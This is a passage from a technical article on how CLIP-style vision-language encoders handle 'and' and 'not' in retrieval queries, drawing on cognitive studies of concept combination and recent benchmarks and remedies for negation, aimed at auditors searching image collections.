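According to Nadin (2012), in *Concepts and fuzzy logic*, Radim Belohlavek and George Klir also defended fuzzy logic by objecting that fuzzy set theory is not a theory of concepts, and that its users need not combine degrees with the standard operators. This is a fair point about the mathematics, but it leaves open whether any formula using only the degrees for A and for B could predict the degree for "A and B". Hampton's experiments suggest that none can.

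### People let a strong match make up for a weak one

Hampton asked about membership as well as typicality, so his membership results avoid the objection that an atypical member is still a member, as a penguin is still a bird. In an experiment described in *Compositionality and Concepts* (2017), 36 people said which of 43 recreational activities were sports and which were games. Four weeks later, the same people said which were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". Anyone who treated the phrase as a logical "and" would have accepted only activities they had earlier put in both categories. They accepted 25% of the games that they had not counted as sports, and 54% of the sports that they had not counted as games. They showed the opposite inconsistency, rejecting an activity they had placed in both, only 11% of the time, so carelessness cannot explain most of the effect.

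In these studies, Hampton found that a simple formula predicted an item's rating for the conjunction from its two separate ratings, with a correlation of about 0.97. A geometric mean, √(pq), probably describes the formula best. Degrees of 0.9 and 0.4 then give 0.6, where the min rule gives 0.4. Hampton compares this to someone who wants a home of at least 80 square metres within an hour of work, but may well take a flat of 70 square metres that is only half an hour away. The geometric mean still behaves partly like "and", because it is zero if either rating is zero.

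Hampton attributes this to people pooling the features of the two concepts. If each concept has three features and an item needs two to belong, the pooled concept has six, and it seems natural to require four. An item with all three features of A and one of B has four, so it counts as "A and B" without counting as B. Pooling also accounts for the guppy. When people combine "pet" and "fish", they drop the features that clash, such as being cuddly or living in the ocean, and the remaining features describe a guppy better than either original concept did. How much clashes depends on the concepts, so Hampton doubts that the right fuzzy formula exists. Aerts, Sozzo and Veloz (2015), in *Quantum Structure of Negation and Conjunction in Human Thought*, found the same kind of overextension with 40 people. They use the mathematics of quantum theory to model it as a mixture of logical reasoning about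 the two concepts and "emergent" reasoning about the combined concept.

Audits are also subject to the guppy effect, in which something is a better example of a combined concept than of either part. A fluorescent water pistol is a poor weapon and perhaps not a very typical toy, but it is an obvious toy weapon. If an auditor scores "toy" and "weapon" separately and takes the lower score, the pistol may end up far down her list. Whole-sentence scoring has an advantage in this case because the encoder was trained on many captions of toy guns and may have learned them as a concept of their own. It loses that advantage when the query just combines two things in one picture, such as "a child and a knife", and the auditor needs both to be present.

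### What CLIP computes for "A and B"

An average and a minimum can disagree badly about such a query. Take these two images.

| Image | "Child" score | "Knife" score | Average | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child holding a knife | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Knife on a chopping board | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A system that averages the scores ranks the two pictures equally. If the chopping-board picture were slightly sharper and scored 0.37 for "knife", it would rank above the picture of the child.

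Alshehri and colleagues examined which of the two CLIP resembles. They used COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with objects from 80 categories marked by annotators. For each pair of categories, they sorted the photographs into those with both objects, only the first, only the second, or neither, and compared the groups' average whole-sentence scores for "A and B". Photographs with both objects had the highest average score for only 60% of the pairs. For the other 40%, photographs with just one of the objects scored higher.

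The whole-sentence score had a correlation of 0.82 with the mean of the two concept scores and 0.74 with the minimum. This alone is weak evidence for averaging, because the mean and the minimum of the same two numbers tend to rise and fall together. In a second, more telling test, changing "and" to "or" in the query barely changed the ranking of the images (a correlation of about 0.94), about as little as a trivial rewording did (0.95). Replacing one of the objects changed the ranking far more.

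To find out where the word "and" goes, Alshehri and colleagues split the query vector in two. Write a and b for the embeddings of the single concepts and t for the embedding of the whole query. The first part of t is its projection onto the span of a and b, and the second part, r, is the remainder, at right angles to that span:

t = αa + ωb + r

The score of an image v is its dot product with t, so it splits in the same way:

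v·t = α(v·a) + ω(v·b) + v·r

The first two terms are a weighted sum of the two concept scores. No choice of weights makes this sum equal the minimum of the two scores, so anything specific to "and" has to come from the remainder r.

The toy encoder from the earlier sections encodes "injury" as (1, 0, 0) and "medical setting" as (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose it encodes "an injury and a medical setting" as (0.8, 0.4, 0.45), which is half of each concept vector plus a remainder of (0, 0, 0.45).

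| Image | From the two concepts | From the remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man bleeding beside a wrecked car (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Patient with a head wound on a ward (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Empty operating theatre (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.59 |

The concept part ranks the images correctly, but the remainder then moves the image of the man by the car above the only one that satisfies the query. A remainder of (0, 0, -0.45) would instead have increased the matching image's lead, so the remainder's effect on the ranking depends on its direction and size.

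In CLIP the weights α and ω are nearly equal. Over 3,081 pairs of COCO categories, the first concept had 52% of the total weight for "and" and 53% for "or". Ranking images by the remainder for "and" alone beats chance, but giving it more weight improved the results only marginally. Whole-sentence scoring reached AUCs of 73% to 86% for "and" and "or", mostly because an image with both objects tends to have a high average anyway. An "and" query to CLIP is therefore useful to the extent that adding up evidence happens to give the logical answer.

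This makes it hard to judge the method from a few searches, since some pairs look perfect and others fail completely.

| Query | AUC | Images in the top ten that lack one or both objects |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 85% | 0 |
| Car and cow | 92% | 5 |
| Fork and laptop | 83% | 8 |
| Stop sign and bus | 60% | 10 |
| Carrot and orange | 61% | 10 |

The query "car and cow" has the best AUC in the table, but half of its top ten results are wrong. The photographs came from a set of 5,000, and some pairs may occur together in fewer than ten of them, in which case no method could return ten correct results. An auditor who tests her tool on "cat and dog" would learn very little about how it handles "fork and laptop".

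### When a wrong detail raises the score

If a model handled "and" correctly, adding a condition to a query could never make it easier to satisfy. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, tested this by keeping the image fixed and changing the text. They used a language model to break captions into objects and relations, then took a short correct description, such as "a log", and added one plausible but false detail, such as "and zebras". They checked the test items against the images by hand. CLIP should score the shorter, true description higher, which random scoring would do half the time.

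| Model | All 509 comparisons | False object added | False relation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.0% | 40.2% | 27.8% |
| NegCLIP | 53.8% | 62.2% | 45.5% |
| CS-CLIP | 76.4% | 73.6% | 79.2% |

CLIP gave the half-truth the higher score in about two thirds of the cases. Kargi and colleagues compare this to the conjunction fallacy described by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, people who had read about a politically radical student named Linda judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller.

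At first sight, averaging does not predict this result. If the false detail matches the image less well than the true one, the average should fall. But the encoder rescales every query vector to length 1, and the average of two different unit vectors is shorter than 1, so rescaling stretches it. With a cosine of c between the two concepts, a query that is simply their rescaled sum gives an image the score

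(score for A + score for B) / √(2 + 2c)

For c = 0.6, the denominator is 1.79. An image that scores 0.25 for the true detail and 0.21 for the false one gets 0.46 / 1.79 = 0.257 for the two together, which is more than the 0.25 for the true detail alone. With this c, adding a false detail raises the score whenever the false detail scores above 79% of the true one's score. Plausible details will often score that high. False relations should do so even more easily, because they may name two objects that are in the picture and get only the relation wrong. That fits CLIP's lower result in the last column.

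Kargi and colleagues attribute the failure to CLIP's training, which never required it to check the parts of a caption. They trained CLIP further to score each part of a caption above a slightly altered, false version of that part, and called the resulting model CS-CLIP. It still uses one vector per text and plain cosine similarity, so the single vector cannot be the whole reason for CLIP's failure. CS-CLIP also did not merely learn to score short captions higher, since in 58.2% of cases it scored a correct longer description above the short one and the false longer one below it.

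On a benchmark by Alshehri and colleagues, NegCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained on scrambled captions, answered 96.0% of the "and" questions correctly, against 68.7% for CLIP. That score may not show that NegCLIP checks for both objects. In the sample question, the image shows a car but no bicycle, and the right answer is "car" instead of "car and bicycle". If all 150 questions follow this pattern, a model could get full marks by always picking the shorter caption. The false details in the half-truth test also suit the scene, which makes them harder to reject than a randomly chosen object.

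An audit usually fixes the query and ranks the images, so half-truths are not direct evidence that it will rank them wrongly. They matter once the audit applies a threshold. With a threshold of 0.255, the image in the calculation above fails the query "A" but passes "A and B", although it does not contain B. An auditor who narrows her search to get a shorter list may find images on it that the broader search left out.

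### What a single query vector can express

How much of this could a better encoder repair? Consider the ideal case, in which a concept score is exactly 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and the query can only add the scores up with weights and apply a threshold. Several operators are then within reach:

- "A and B": weights 1 and 1, threshold 1.5.
- "A or B": weights 1 and 1, threshold 0.5.
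- "A and not B": weights 1 and -1, threshold 0.5.

"And" and "or" have the same weights, so they rank images identically and differ only in the cutoff for a match. This makes it less surprising that swapping the two words hardly changes CLIP's ranking.

A single weighted sum with a threshold cannot express "both or neither". Suppose an auditor wants to check that a website puts a warning label on gory pictures and on no others. The query should match pictures with both gore and a label, and pictures with neither. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. Pictures with both must pass, so w₁ + w₂ ≥ θ. Pictures with neither must pass, so 0 ≥ θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. But pictures with only one of the two must fail, so w₁ < θ and w₂ < θ, which add up to w₁ + w₂ < 2θ. This contradicts the previous sum, so no choice of weights and threshold works. The opposite query, "exactly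 one of the two", fails for the same reason. The auditor can instead run "gore and not label" and "label and not gore" separately and merge the results.

Real scores are not 0 and 1, and that puts a condition on "and" as well. Suppose that, for both concepts, scores vary between a lowest and a highest value when the concept is present, and never exceed some ceiling when it is absent. The weakest image with both concepts has a sum of twice the lowest present score. The strongest image with only one has the highest present score plus the ceiling. A simple sum therefore separates them only if

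lowest present score - ceiling for absent > highest present score - lowest present score

The gap between present and absent scores must be wider than the spread of the present scores. If present scores run from 0.20 to 0.35 and absent ones reach 0.18, the gap is 0.02 and the spread is 0.15, so the sum fails, even though each concept's scores alone perfectly separate images with the concept from images without it. The gap must be more than twice the spread with three concepts, and more than three times the spread with four.

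A query vector's score is linear in the coordinates of the image's embedding, but the encoder can use some of those coordinates to represent combinations. In principle, a single vector could pick out exactly the images that show a child together with a knife, if the embedding had a direction for that combination. With a suitable direction, it could even pick out the images that show both or neither. But an embedding has only a few hundred coordinates, far fewer than the number of possible combinations.

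### How many result sets fit into the space

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on this. Suppose a collection holds n items and a user may want any set of k of them. For each such set there has to be a query vector that scores all k items above all the others, with a gap of at least 2γ so that small errors don't spoil the result. If all vectors have length 1 and d coordinates, then

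number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The proof starts with two different sets S and T, an item i that is only in S, and an item j that is only in T. The query for S must score i above j by at least 2γ, and the query for T must score j above i by at least 2γ. Because the queries rank the two items in opposite orders by these margins, they must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so the large ball can hold at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small ones.

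Turned round, the formula gives the smallest number of coordinates that could possibly suffice. These are the values for a gap of 0.2.

| Items in the collection | Any 2 items | Any 10 | Any 100 | Any 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 100 million | 16 | 71 | 617 | 5,217 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 90 | 809 | 7,137 |

A CLIP model with 512 coordinates thus cannot return every possible set of 100 from a collection of 100 million with that gap. But the gap is very large for CLIP. Alshehri and colleagues put the typical CLIP score of an image for an object it contains at only about 0.22. With a gap of 0.02, the formula gives 421 coordinates in the last row instead of 809, so 512 would no longer be ruled out.

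On the other hand, the true requirement is probably much higher than the formula says. Weller and colleagues dropped the encoder altogether and let a computer adjust the item and query vectors directly until every pair of items had a query that returned it. For 100 items the formula asks for 4 coordinates, but the computer needed more than 18. By extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that 512 coordinates suffice for all pairs from about 500,000 items, and 4,096 for all pairs from about 250 million. (A failed search does not prove that no solution exists, so these figures are estimates and not limits.)

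They also built a test called LIMIT from simple text. Each of its 50,000 short documents lists what a person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Exactly two documents answer each query, and the answers cover nearly every pairing of 46 people. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right documents among their first 100 results. BM25, a standard word-search method, was almost perfect, but it did far worse on a small version where synonyms replaced the words. When the collection contained only the 46 relevant people, the best embedding model still found fewer than 60% of the right answers in its first two results. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents, answered every query correctly.

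The tested models do poorly on the small version of LIMIT even though their vectors are long enough to solve it. Directly adjusted vectors solve it with 12 coordinates, and the models had between 1,024 and 4,096, so the theorem doesn't explain their poor results. Training on similar questions hardly helped. One model went from finding almost none of the right documents in its first ten results to finding at most 2.8% of them. This is more worrying for an auditor than the theorem's limit, because an encoder with longer vectors would not necessarily fix it.

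The theorem is less of a threat to an audit than it may seem, because it concerns a user who might want any possible set of items. There are about 10^442 ways to choose 100 items from a million, and nearly all of them are sets that nobody would ask for. An auditor with a vocabulary of 1,000 concepts can form 499,500 queries of the form "A and B". If none of the result sets contains another, the same argument about balls applies to them, and the minimum it gives is only 6 coordinates. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an embedding that small, but it doesn't prove that 6 or even 512 coordinates are enough in practice. Weller and colleagues note that they have no bound for users who tolerate some mistakes, and that they cannot say in advance which kinds of combination will fail. The limit also applies only to what a single query vector returns. An auditor who retrieves the items for each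 concept separately, and keeps those on both lists, needs the encoder to get 1,000 sets right instead of 499,500.

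## Negation: whether "not" excludes anything

CLIP and similar encoders usually mishandle "not", so a search returns images the auditor wanted to exclude, whereas an error with "and" returns images that match only part of her query. Changes to the encoder or the query vector have so far corrected only part of the problem with "not".

### Three meanings of "not"

"Not in a medical setting" can mean that a medical setting is absent. It can also mean the opposite of a medical setting, as "not hot" often suggests "cold". Or it can express a lack of interest, so medical content counts neither for nor against an image.

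An audit that searches for wounds outside medical settings needs "not a medical setting" to mean that a medical setting is absent. "Not" can't mean "the opposite of" here, because hospitals have no opposite, and a beach, a kitchen and a motorway all satisfy the query equally well. Reading "not" as a lack of interest in the setting is too weak, because a wound on a hospital ward would then rank as high as the same wound at the roadside.

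We can check whether a system excludes anything by running a query that includes "not a hospital bed" on two photographs that differ only in whether a hospital bed is visible. If "not" means absence, the photograph without the bed ranks higher. If it means lack of interest, the two tie. If the photograph with the bed ranks higher, the system has treated "not" as "and".

### How encoders handle "no"

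The largest test is NegBench, from *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025). It has about 79,000 examples in 18 variations and draws on photographs, videos and chest X-rays. In the retrieval part, the system must find the photograph that a caption came from. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues made these captions by adding a true statement about something missing (such as "There is no umbrella in the image") to ordinary captions and having a language model reword the result. In the multiple-choice part, the system must pick the one true caption out of four. Some captions affirm something ("This image includes a car"), some deny something ("This image does not include a bicycle") and some do both.

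Most of the CLIP models scored close to 25% on the multiple-choice questions, which is what guessing would give. OpenAI's original CLIP did best, scoring 39% on COCO photographs. Larger models did no better, and neither did SigLIP and AIMV2, two newer encoders with different training. On another collection of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the true caption affirmed something and 3% when it denied something, which is so far below guessing that it suggests a systematic error. Given a picture of a car, CLIP tends to score "does not include a car" higher than "does not include a bicycle", because the first caption names something in the picture.

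In NegBench's retrieval part, adding the denial lowered the share of queries whose photograph appeared among the first five results from 54.8% to 48.0%. This test can't show whether a system excludes anything, because only the photograph that the caption came from counts as correct, and the rest of the caption still describes it. A system could therefore do well by ignoring the denial. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that deleting the denied phrase raised the share of queries whose photograph came first from 25.0% to 29.4%, close to the 30.4% for the original captions.

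A harder version of the retrieval test uses 10,000 pairs of generated images that differ in a single object, so one image of each pair violates the query. NegCLIP lost 23.0 points when the queries contained negation, and ConCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained specifically on negated captions, lost 18.0.

The polarity test of Alshehri and colleagues comes closest to what an audit needs. It ranks the COCO photographs for the query "no X" and measures how often a photograph without X outscores one with X (the AUC). CLIP's AUC is 11.2%, while a ranking unrelated to X would score about 50%. CLIP ranks the photographs almost the same way for "no X" as for "a X", which finds photographs with X at an AUC of 88%. The two rankings correlate at 0.94. The query "neither A nor B" also fails, since photographs with neither object did not have the highest average score for any pair of categories.

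Alshehri and colleagues ran the same test on five retrained models and also measured how well each model picks captions.

| Model | Ranking images for "no X" (AUC) | Choosing between two captions, negation questions | NegBench multiple choice, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 11.2% | 58.0% | 39.3% |
| NegCLIP | 9.3% | 66.0% | 28.7% |
| ConCLIP | 17.2% | 67.7% | 25.7% |
| CLIP, retrained on NegBench-style data | 12.7% | 73.7% | 54.5% |
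| NegCLIP, retrained on NegBench-style data | 10.9% | 77.3% | 56.2% |
| NegationCLIP | 19.0% | 76.3% | 31.0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The retrained NegCLIP is the best model in the table at choosing captions and the second worst at ranking images. These invented scores show how both results can be true.

| Image | Score for "a bicycle" | Score for "no bicycle" | Caption with the higher score |
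|---|---|---|---|
| Street with a bicycle | 0.30 | 0.25 | "a bicycle" (right) |
| Street without a bicycle | 0.16 | 0.18 | "no bicycle" (right) |

The model picks the right caption for both images, but an auditor who searches for "no bicycle" gets the street with the bicycle first, because it scores 0.25 and the other image scores 0.18. The model can choose captions correctly if the score for "no bicycle" rises more slowly than the score for "a bicycle" when a bicycle appears, but it can rank images correctly only if the "no bicycle" score falls. Multiple-choice results are therefore weak evidence that a concept query will exclude anything.

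### The same failure in text

Text encoders have similar trouble with negation. NevIR, a 2024 benchmark for text search, has pairs of documents that differ mainly in a negation, with one query for each document. A system gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so random guessing scores 25%. Vexler and colleagues measured 25.6% with an ordinary encoder and 50.8% with their own method, which works on the scores outside the encoder.

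Vexler and colleagues also examined how "not" affects each item's score, using six encoders for text or images. Adding a concept B to a query for A raises some items' scores and lowers others. Adding "not B" should change each score in the opposite direction, but in 69% to 78% of cases, depending on the encoder, it changed the score in the same direction as B did. A photograph of a man with a dog scored 0.35 for "dog", 0.27 for "dog and giraffe" and 0.26 for "dog but not giraffe". The photograph satisfies the last query, yet excluding giraffes lowered its score about as much as asking for one. The measurements did not support the researchers' expectation that "not" would at least weaken the concept's effect.

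### Too few negated captions

People write captions about what is in a picture, so they seldom use negation. *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi et al., 2026) cites a count from the NegationCLIP work, which found a negation word in only 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B. That is still about 2.8 million captions, so an encoder trained on them has enough examples of the words, but useful contrasts are much rarer. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti et al., 2026) points out that a training batch hardly ever contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass". Without such pairs, an encoder can match captions to images quite well using only the things the captions name.

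The scarcity of captions with negation does not seem to explain the whole problem, because retraining CLIP with more of them only moved its result on the polarity test from 11.2% to 12.7%. Alhamoud and colleagues had used a language model to write about 70 million captions for some 10 million images, and an object detector to check that the objects described as absent were really missing. The extra training may have taught the wrong skill, since much of it consisted of choosing among four captions for one image, which a model can learn without reversing its ranking of images.

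### A signal that is present but weak

CLIP's text encoder does register the word "no". Sammani and colleagues had a language model negate 4,000 COCO captions, then trained a simple linear classifier to tell the originals from the negated versions using the numbers inside the encoder. At the fourth layer, the classifier was at least 99% accurate for all three CLIP models they tried. This is an easy task, though, because the classifier only has to detect that a caption contains some negation, not identify what is negated.

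Alhamoud and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they plotted CLIP's caption embeddings in two dimensions, the affirmative and negated captions overlapped. But such a plot shows only the largest differences between vectors, and a classifier can find a small difference if it is consistent. The two results are compatible if "no" moves the vector a short distance in a consistent direction.

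Alshehri and colleagues measured how useful that movement is. As they had done for "and", they split the vector for "no X" into a part along the vector for X and a remainder. When photographs are ranked by the remainder alone, those without X outscore those with X 68% of the time (an AUC of 68%), but this effect is too small to offset the part along X, which favors photographs with X. Multiplying the remainder by larger and larger factors raised the AUC for "no X" from 12% to about 66%, still well short of CLIP's 88% for X itself. For "neither A nor B", the remainder has an AUC of 17%, so amplifying it can't help.

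### Whether one vector can express absence

A more radical explanation is that no encoder of this type could do better. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song et al., 2025) argues that an ideal CLIP is impossible, and part of its argument concerns negation.

1. Texts and images are vectors of length 1, and cosine similarity measures how well they match.
2. A text should be less similar to its own negation than to any other text, and an image of a cat should be less similar to "not a cat" than to any other text.
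3. To meet these demands, negation must reverse the vector. If "a cat" is at c, "not a cat" must be at -c.
4. "Not a cat" and "not a dog" should be more similar to each other than "a cat" and "a dog" are, because both are true of almost everything.
5. But if the negated texts are at -c and -d, their similarity is (-c)·(-d) = c·d, the same as for "a cat" and "a dog".

The algebra in the last step is correct, so the demands do conflict, but an audit can drop one of them. The similarity between "not a cat" and "not a dog" matters for comparing texts with texts, but an auditor of images compares texts with images. Without that demand, she can use the reversed vector, -c. It gives an image v the score v·(-c) = -(v·c), so it ranks all images in exactly the opposite order to "a cat". Since CLIP's AUC for "a X" is 88%, reversing the vector gives 88% on the polarity test. A single vector can therefore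 express absence, although CLIP's text encoder does not produce that vector when it reads "no".

*SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) offers another proof that a single vector can't represent "not a cat". Suppose a vector gives every image without a cat a score of at least β + δ and every image with a cat at most β, where δ is a positive margin. No vector can be close to many unrelated images at once, so the average score of m unrelated images without cats is at most about 1/√m. This limit shrinks towards 0 as m grows, so β + δ can't be positive. The paper treats this as a contradiction, but a negative β can satisfy it. For example, if images with cats score -0.25 or less and all others score -0.15 or more, then β is -0.25 and δ is 0.10, which the proof allows.

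Kim and colleagues make a more limited claim, about what training can teach. In their model, each concept has its own direction at right angles to the rest, and an image can contain a concept or lack it but never has a negative amount of it. Training moves the vector for the caption "a cat without a dog" towards the vectors of its images. None of these images contains a dog, so their average has a dog component of zero, and so does the best-matching caption vector. A dog in a picture therefore doesn't change the score. The caption would exclude dogs only if its dog component were negative.

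This covers only the half of training that pulls matching pairs together. The other half pushes each caption away from the other images in the batch, some of which may contain dogs. Kim and colleagues reply that the push mostly teaches a general response to "without", because every such caption contains that word and very few name any particular excluded object. ConCLIP behaves this way. Alhamoud and colleagues found that it maps negated captions about different objects to nearly the same point. But the model predicts that a negated caption will match images with and without the excluded object equally well, whereas CLIP strongly favours the images with it. A scarcity of useful contrasts in training explains that preference better, since an encoder that has seen few of them is still far from the optimum the model describes.

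### Retraining and steering the encoder

As a control in their retraining experiment, Alhamoud and colleagues continued CLIP's training on the same images with the ordinary captions. The retrieval columns show how often the right COCO photograph was among the first five results.

| Additional training | Retrieval, ordinary captions | Retrieval, captions with a denial | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
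| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Ordinary captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Negated captions and multiple-choice questions | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Training on negated captions improved retrieval for queries containing a negation by 9.8 points, but training on ordinary captions alone accounted for 6.5 of those points. Adding multiple-choice training improved multiple-choice performance but reversed much of the retrieval gain.

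According to Vexler and colleagues, training a text encoder on logical queries doubled its base model's mean average precision on queries such as "A but not B", from 0.057 to 0.114. Its score on "A and B" queries also rose, from 0.045 to 0.083, so much of the gain on negation probably comes from better matching in general.

Sammani and colleagues object to scoring retrieval by a single correct photograph, because COCO has many similar scenes and several may satisfy a query. Instead, they had a multimodal language model check whether the retrieved image showed the right scene and, if so, whether the excluded object was missing. NegCLIP's first result passed both checks for 53.1% of queries, against 40.3% for CLIP. Sammani and colleagues credit the wider range of contrasts in NegCLIP's training, but the separate figures for each check suggest that NegCLIP is no better at excluding objects.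 Its first result showed the right scene for 62.0% of queries, against 47.2% for CLIP. Among those right scenes, the excluded object was missing in 86% of cases for NegCLIP and 85% for CLIP. NegCLIP finds the right scene more often, probably because its developers trained it on COCO, and in most scenes the excluded object would have been missing anyway.

Steering leaves the encoder's weights alone. The classifier that detects negated captions defines a direction w inside the text encoder, and Sammani and colleagues push the internal vector h a little way along it at every layer:

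new h = (1 - α)h + α|h|w

They found that α = 0.13 worked best and that larger values distorted the rest of the query. Their main test ran 900 short queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, against 25,000 photographs. With the largest of three judges, the first result was right for 54.3% of queries with steering, 44.9% with plain CLIP and 53.1% with the CLIP that Alhamoud and colleagues had retrained. With the two smaller judges, the retrained model was slightly ahead of steering. The differences between steering and the retrained model are all small, and steering needs only 4,000 captions and no images. Only about half of the first five results were right under either method.

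Sammani and colleagues also tested unusual scenes, such as a giraffe indoors, but with only ten queries. Steering ranked a correct image first for eight of them, and CLIP did so for six. NegCLIP and the version of CLIP that Alhamoud and colleagues retrained each did so for five, and ConCLIP for none.

### Changing the query vector

The remaining methods split the query into a wanted part a and an excluded part b, and encode each as an affirmative phrase. Projection only stops medical content from raising an image's score, as the surgical close-up in the toy example showed. Kim and colleagues call this "dilution" and contrast it with the rejection that a search needs.

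*SpaceVLM* starts from regions. It draws a cap on the sphere around a, containing everything with a cosine of at least t, and another around b. The images the searcher wants lie in the first cap and outside the second. To score them, the method takes the direction at the centre of that region. If θ is the angle between a and b, and α is the angle whose cosine is t, this direction is

[sin(α + θ/2) a - sin(α - θ/2) b] / sin θ

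The region method produces a single query vector, a weighted difference of a and b. If the two concepts have a cosine of 0.8 and t is 0.9, the formula gives 1.16a - 0.21b, whereas projection, rescaled to length 1, gives 1.67a - 1.33b. The region method therefore moves the query away from the excluded concept much less. If the cosine between the concepts is below 2t² - 1, the caps don't overlap, the weight on b becomes positive and the query moves towards the concept it should exclude. This threshold is 0.62 for t = 0.9 and 0.81 for t = 0.95.

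Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues recommend values of t between 0.90 and 0.95, tuned for each dataset. With these values, *SpaceVLM* raised CLIP's multiple-choice accuracy on COCO from 39.2% to 66.3%. Most of the gain came from captions that only deny something, where accuracy rose from 6.6% to 71.8%. When the right answer had the form "A but not B", the form of the auditor's query, accuracy rose from 38.4% to only 50.0%. In retrieval with a denial, the share of right photographs among the first five results rose from 47.9% to 55.1%, about the level for ordinary captions. As with deleting the denial, this improvement doesn't show that the method excludes anything.

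Any weighted difference also lets a strong match for *a* offset the presence of *b*. Under plain subtraction in the toy example, the image of the man beside the wrecked car scores 0.80 - 0.48 = 0.32 before rescaling. An image with an injury score of 0.99 and a medical score of 0.60 ranks higher, at 0.39.

### Adding a penalty

Two methods from late 2026 need no retraining and add a second number to the score. *Know-Thy-Not*, from October, computes the projected query's score for an image and then subtracts a penalty for the excluded concept. When there is one wanted concept, the penalty is, apart from a constant,

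w × σ(50 × (score for b - score for a))

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is 0. The penalty therefore takes full effect only if the image matches the excluded concept better than the wanted one.

To test whether "not" excludes anything, Kim and colleagues built COCO-Confusion, in which every image contains the wanted object and some also contain the excluded one, so ignoring the exclusion doesn't help. The table gives mean average precision on COCO-Confusion and the share of correct photographs among the first five results in NegBench retrieval.

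| Method | COCO-Confusion | NegBench retrieval with a denial |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.2% | 57.9% |
| NegCLIP | 64.4% | 65.2% |
| CLIP retrained by Alhamoud and colleagues | 68.8% | 52.3% |
| NegationCLIP | 72.9% | 62.0% |
| Projection | 73.2% | 58.3% |
| *Know-Thy-Not* | 82.8% | 62.0% |

NegCLIP is best at NegBench retrieval but barely better than CLIP at telling images with the excluded object from images without it. A random order scores roughly the share of correct images in a gallery, which can exceed one half, so CLIP's 63.2% doesn't mean that it excludes anything. The plain CLIP here is a different version from the one that Alhamoud and colleagues retrained, so small differences mean little. *Know-Thy-Not* is clearly ahead on COCO-Confusion, and the result held for nine encoders, with scores between 81% and 87%.

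An auditor could not use this method unchanged on a large corpus, because Kim and colleagues set the weight w to one divided by the square root of the number of candidates. The weight is 0.1 for a gallery of 100 images and 0.014 for 5,000. For the 5.85 billion images of LAION-5B it would be 0.000013, so the penalty would have almost no effect, leaving little more than projection. The auditor would have to choose a larger weight or apply the penalty to a short list.

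*Negation Through Affirmation*, from November, deletes the denied phrase, matches the rest of the caption to the image and subtracts a correction if the denied object seems to be present. If the caption only denies something, the method reverses the score for the denied object. Accuracy on the COCO multiple-choice questions rose from 39.3% to 78.7%, but the method compared the four answers with one another, and a search has no alternative answers to compare. Without that comparison, it scored 70.3%.

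Pokhrel and colleagues also report which steps improved retrieval. Each row adds one step, and the figures show the share of queries for which the correct result ranked first.

| Step | COCO photographs | MSR-VTT videos |
|---|---|---|
| Full caption | 25.0% | 24.7% |
| Delete the denied phrase | 29.4% | 27.0% |
| Combine the rankings from two wordings | 31.7% | 30.4% |
| Penalise the denied object | 33.3% | 30.6% |

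The penalty is the only step that excludes anything. It adds 1.5 points on photographs and 0.2 on videos, and the gain on videos could be chance. Results on COCO-Confusion suggest that a penalty matters much more when many candidates contain the excluded object. An audit for injuries outside hospitals is such a case, because a search for injuries returns many hospital scenes.

A penalty can act only on what the encoder detects. Pokhrel and colleagues warn that a weak score doesn't prove an object is absent, because the object may be small, half hidden or hard to recognise. Some exclusions also don't concern objects. Knowing that a picture contains a skier and a camera doesn't settle whether it shows "a skier not looking at the camera".

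The remedies an auditor can use also depend on what she has stored. Projection, regions and *Know-Thy-Not*'s penalty work with existing image embeddings. Steering does too, because it changes only the text encoder. Retraining usually changes the image vectors as well, so she would have to embed the whole corpus again. Kang and colleagues propose comparing every word with every patch of the image and scoring the results with a small neural network. This raised multiple-choice accuracy on COCO from 41.5% to 48.6%, but it needs a vector for each patch, and published collections normally store only one per image.

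### What the auditor gets back

If the auditor types "an injury, not in a medical setting" and the encoder treats "not" as "and", the query vector in the toy example points halfway between "injury" and "medical setting".

| Image | Query "injury" | Query with a failed "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with a head wound on a ward | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Close-up of a surgical wound | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Man bleeding beside a wrecked car | 0.80 | 0.72 |
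| Empty operating theatre | 0.00 | 0.36 |

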